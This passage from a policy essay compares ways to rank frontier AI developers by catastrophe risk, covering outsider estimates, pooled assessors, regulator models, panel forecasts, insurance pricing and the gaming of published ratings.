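Suppose developer A estimates its own risk at 0.3% and developer B estimates its own at 0.8%, while the same outsider estimates both at 1%. A's figure is lower either because A is more optimistic or because it knows something the outsider doesn't. A regulator can ask A which it is. If A and the outsider also publish the steps behind their estimates, they can find the assumption that causes the gap, as in US nuclear regulation.

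If officials averaged each developer's estimate with the outsider's, a developer that expected the outsider to estimate 1% could lower the average to 0.5% by submitting zero. It would be safer to compare companies on the outsider's estimates alone and to use the developers' estimates to find out what the outsider may have missed.

This arrangement requires an outsider with enough access to produce a numerical estimate worth comparing. Both parties must also be willing to state a number, and so far Anthropic and METR have both preferred to describe the risk in words.

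### Assigned assessors and pooled money

A public body could choose each company's assessor and pay it from a common fund. The similar scheme in Gujarat also relied on random re-checks, but a probability cannot be re-checked. A second assessor could still repeat some of the tests and interviews, which would at least catch an assessor that had not done the work.

Finding enough assessors would be much harder than paying them. Keeping six assessors at each of five developers year-round would take 30 people, more than METR's entire technical staff. At an assumed cost of $500,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic plans to invest annually in its partnership with Accenture.

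With so few assessors, random assignment would not help much, but having them assess some of the same companies could make their estimates more comparable. Suppose one assessor puts company A's risk at 1% and company B's at 0.5%, while another puts both B's and company C's at 1%. A and C have the same estimate, but the second assessor rates B twice as high as the first does, so on the first assessor's scale C's risk is about 0.5%, half of A's. One shared company is too few to be sure that the second assessor generally gives higher estimates, so the public body would need to arrange several overlaps and repeat them over the years.

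The fund would also need a legal basis, because if contributions were voluntary, a developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad report. Pooling is meant to remove that pressure. An industry body may be set up sooner than a public one. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Common standards would make their reports easier to compare. But if the body also picked the assessors, the companies would still be jointly choosing who judged them.

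### A regulator's own model

A regulator could apply one formula to every company, as banking regulators do with the output floor. An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), suggests a simpler version. Within six months, government agencies would publish AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance.

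The proposal is modeled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. A biosafety level specifies the precautions a laboratory needs for a given pathogen, but not how likely that laboratory is to have a leak. Officials can therefore set such levels without being able to calculate the probability of a disaster. Companies at the same level face the same rules, and a buyer or insurer could not use the levels to compare them.

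A formula that produced probabilities would be more useful for comparing developers, but the methods are unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading approaches, drew on a workshop of 22 experts, and set out a research agenda of open questions.

Even a crude formula could rank companies fairly well, unless it left out something that differs between them. For example, if the formula counted only released models, a company could improve its score by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.

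### A panel's probabilities and each company's tests

Conditional forecasts are another way to divide the work. A panel estimates how much risk would follow from a given test result, and the same estimates apply to every company. Testers then supply each company's results.

Suppose the panel judges that, without safeguards, a model with a high level of biological skill would add 1% to the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic, and a model with a medium level would add 0.2%. (These figures are invented and don't account for the possibility that attackers could switch to a rival's model.) Company A has a high-level model with safeguards that stop 90% of capable attackers. Company B has a medium-level model with safeguards that stop only 30%.

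| | Panel's figure without safeguards | Attackers who get through | Estimated added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Company B | 0.2% | 70% | 0.14% |

B comes out as more dangerous, although its model is less capable. If both of the panel's figures were ten times too high, the order would stay the same. But if only the figure for the medium level were wrong, and should have been 0.1%, B's risk would fall to 0.07% and the order would reverse. The panel would therefore need to estimate the ratio between levels carefully, even if it could not get the absolute risk right.

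The panel would not need any company's secrets, and no company could influence the panel's probabilities by withdrawing access. Someone would still have to measure capabilities and safeguards, ideally an outsider who runs the same tests for every company. The method suits biological and cyber misuse better than loss of control, because tests for misuse are at least partly related to the harm.

### What an insurance price can show

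An insurer has a commercial reason to price risk accurately, because it loses money if its premiums are too low and customers if they are too high. It can also refuse to cover a developer that won't answer its questions. If two developers bought identical policies, the difference in price would help compare their risks.

However, insurers price the loss they expect to pay, and every policy has a limit. Suppose each of two developers buys $1 billion of cover:

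| | Yearly chance of a $1 billion accident | Yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Insurer's expected payout | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $10.1 million | About $1 billion |
| Developer B | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | $6 million | About $10 billion |

B would pay the lower premium although it is ten times as likely to cause the catastrophe. The insurer would pay the same $1 billion for either kind of disaster, so it has little reason to investigate the worse one in detail. Raising the limit would help only up to the amount that would bankrupt the insurer, and no premium could reflect a disaster that left nobody to make a claim.

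Insurance prices could therefore be used to compare developers on serious accidents, but they could be misleading about catastrophes. Even the market for insuring serious AI accidents is undeveloped. Insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. They also recommend that governments require the frontier developers they buy from to have explicit cover for AI risks.

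### Gaming and false precision

Critics of rankings expect companies to try to raise their scores instead of reducing risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. Companies can also change what outsiders measure. A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests when it came out in July 2025. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

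A rating can still serve its purpose when companies try to game it. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create reputational pressure. A company that strengthens its filters to do better in Gray Swan's attacks has probably also made its model harder to misuse, provided it could not train on those attacks. Keeping the tests private and changing them often makes such training harder. In California, a company that breaks its own published framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so it has less to gain from making specific commitments that earn points from SaferAI but that it doesn't intend to keep.

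False precision is harder to avoid. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, so its grade fell to a C in the July index. A few slightly higher marks would have prevented the drop. Estimates of catastrophe risk are much less certain than grades for published practices, but a league table of them could look just as exact.

One remedy is to publish ranges and not rank companies whose ranges overlap heavily. Another is to act only on large differences. In the earlier example, an assessor who was typically off by a factor of three ranked two developers correctly only 66% of the time when one posed twice the risk of the other. With a tenfold difference, the same assessor would rank them correctly 92% of the time. A regulator could reasonably use such estimates to decide which of two companies to inspect first when their estimated risks are far apart, but not to award a contract based on a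 20% difference.

Readers may still use ranges to rank developers, but without any published comparison of risk, they will probably keep using letter grades that were never meant to measure it. This is a good reason to publish better comparisons, but not to give them legal force immediately. A licensing rule based on a mistaken ranking could keep the safer model off the market, which is worse than the embarrassment a company suffers when a nonprofit makes the same mistake.
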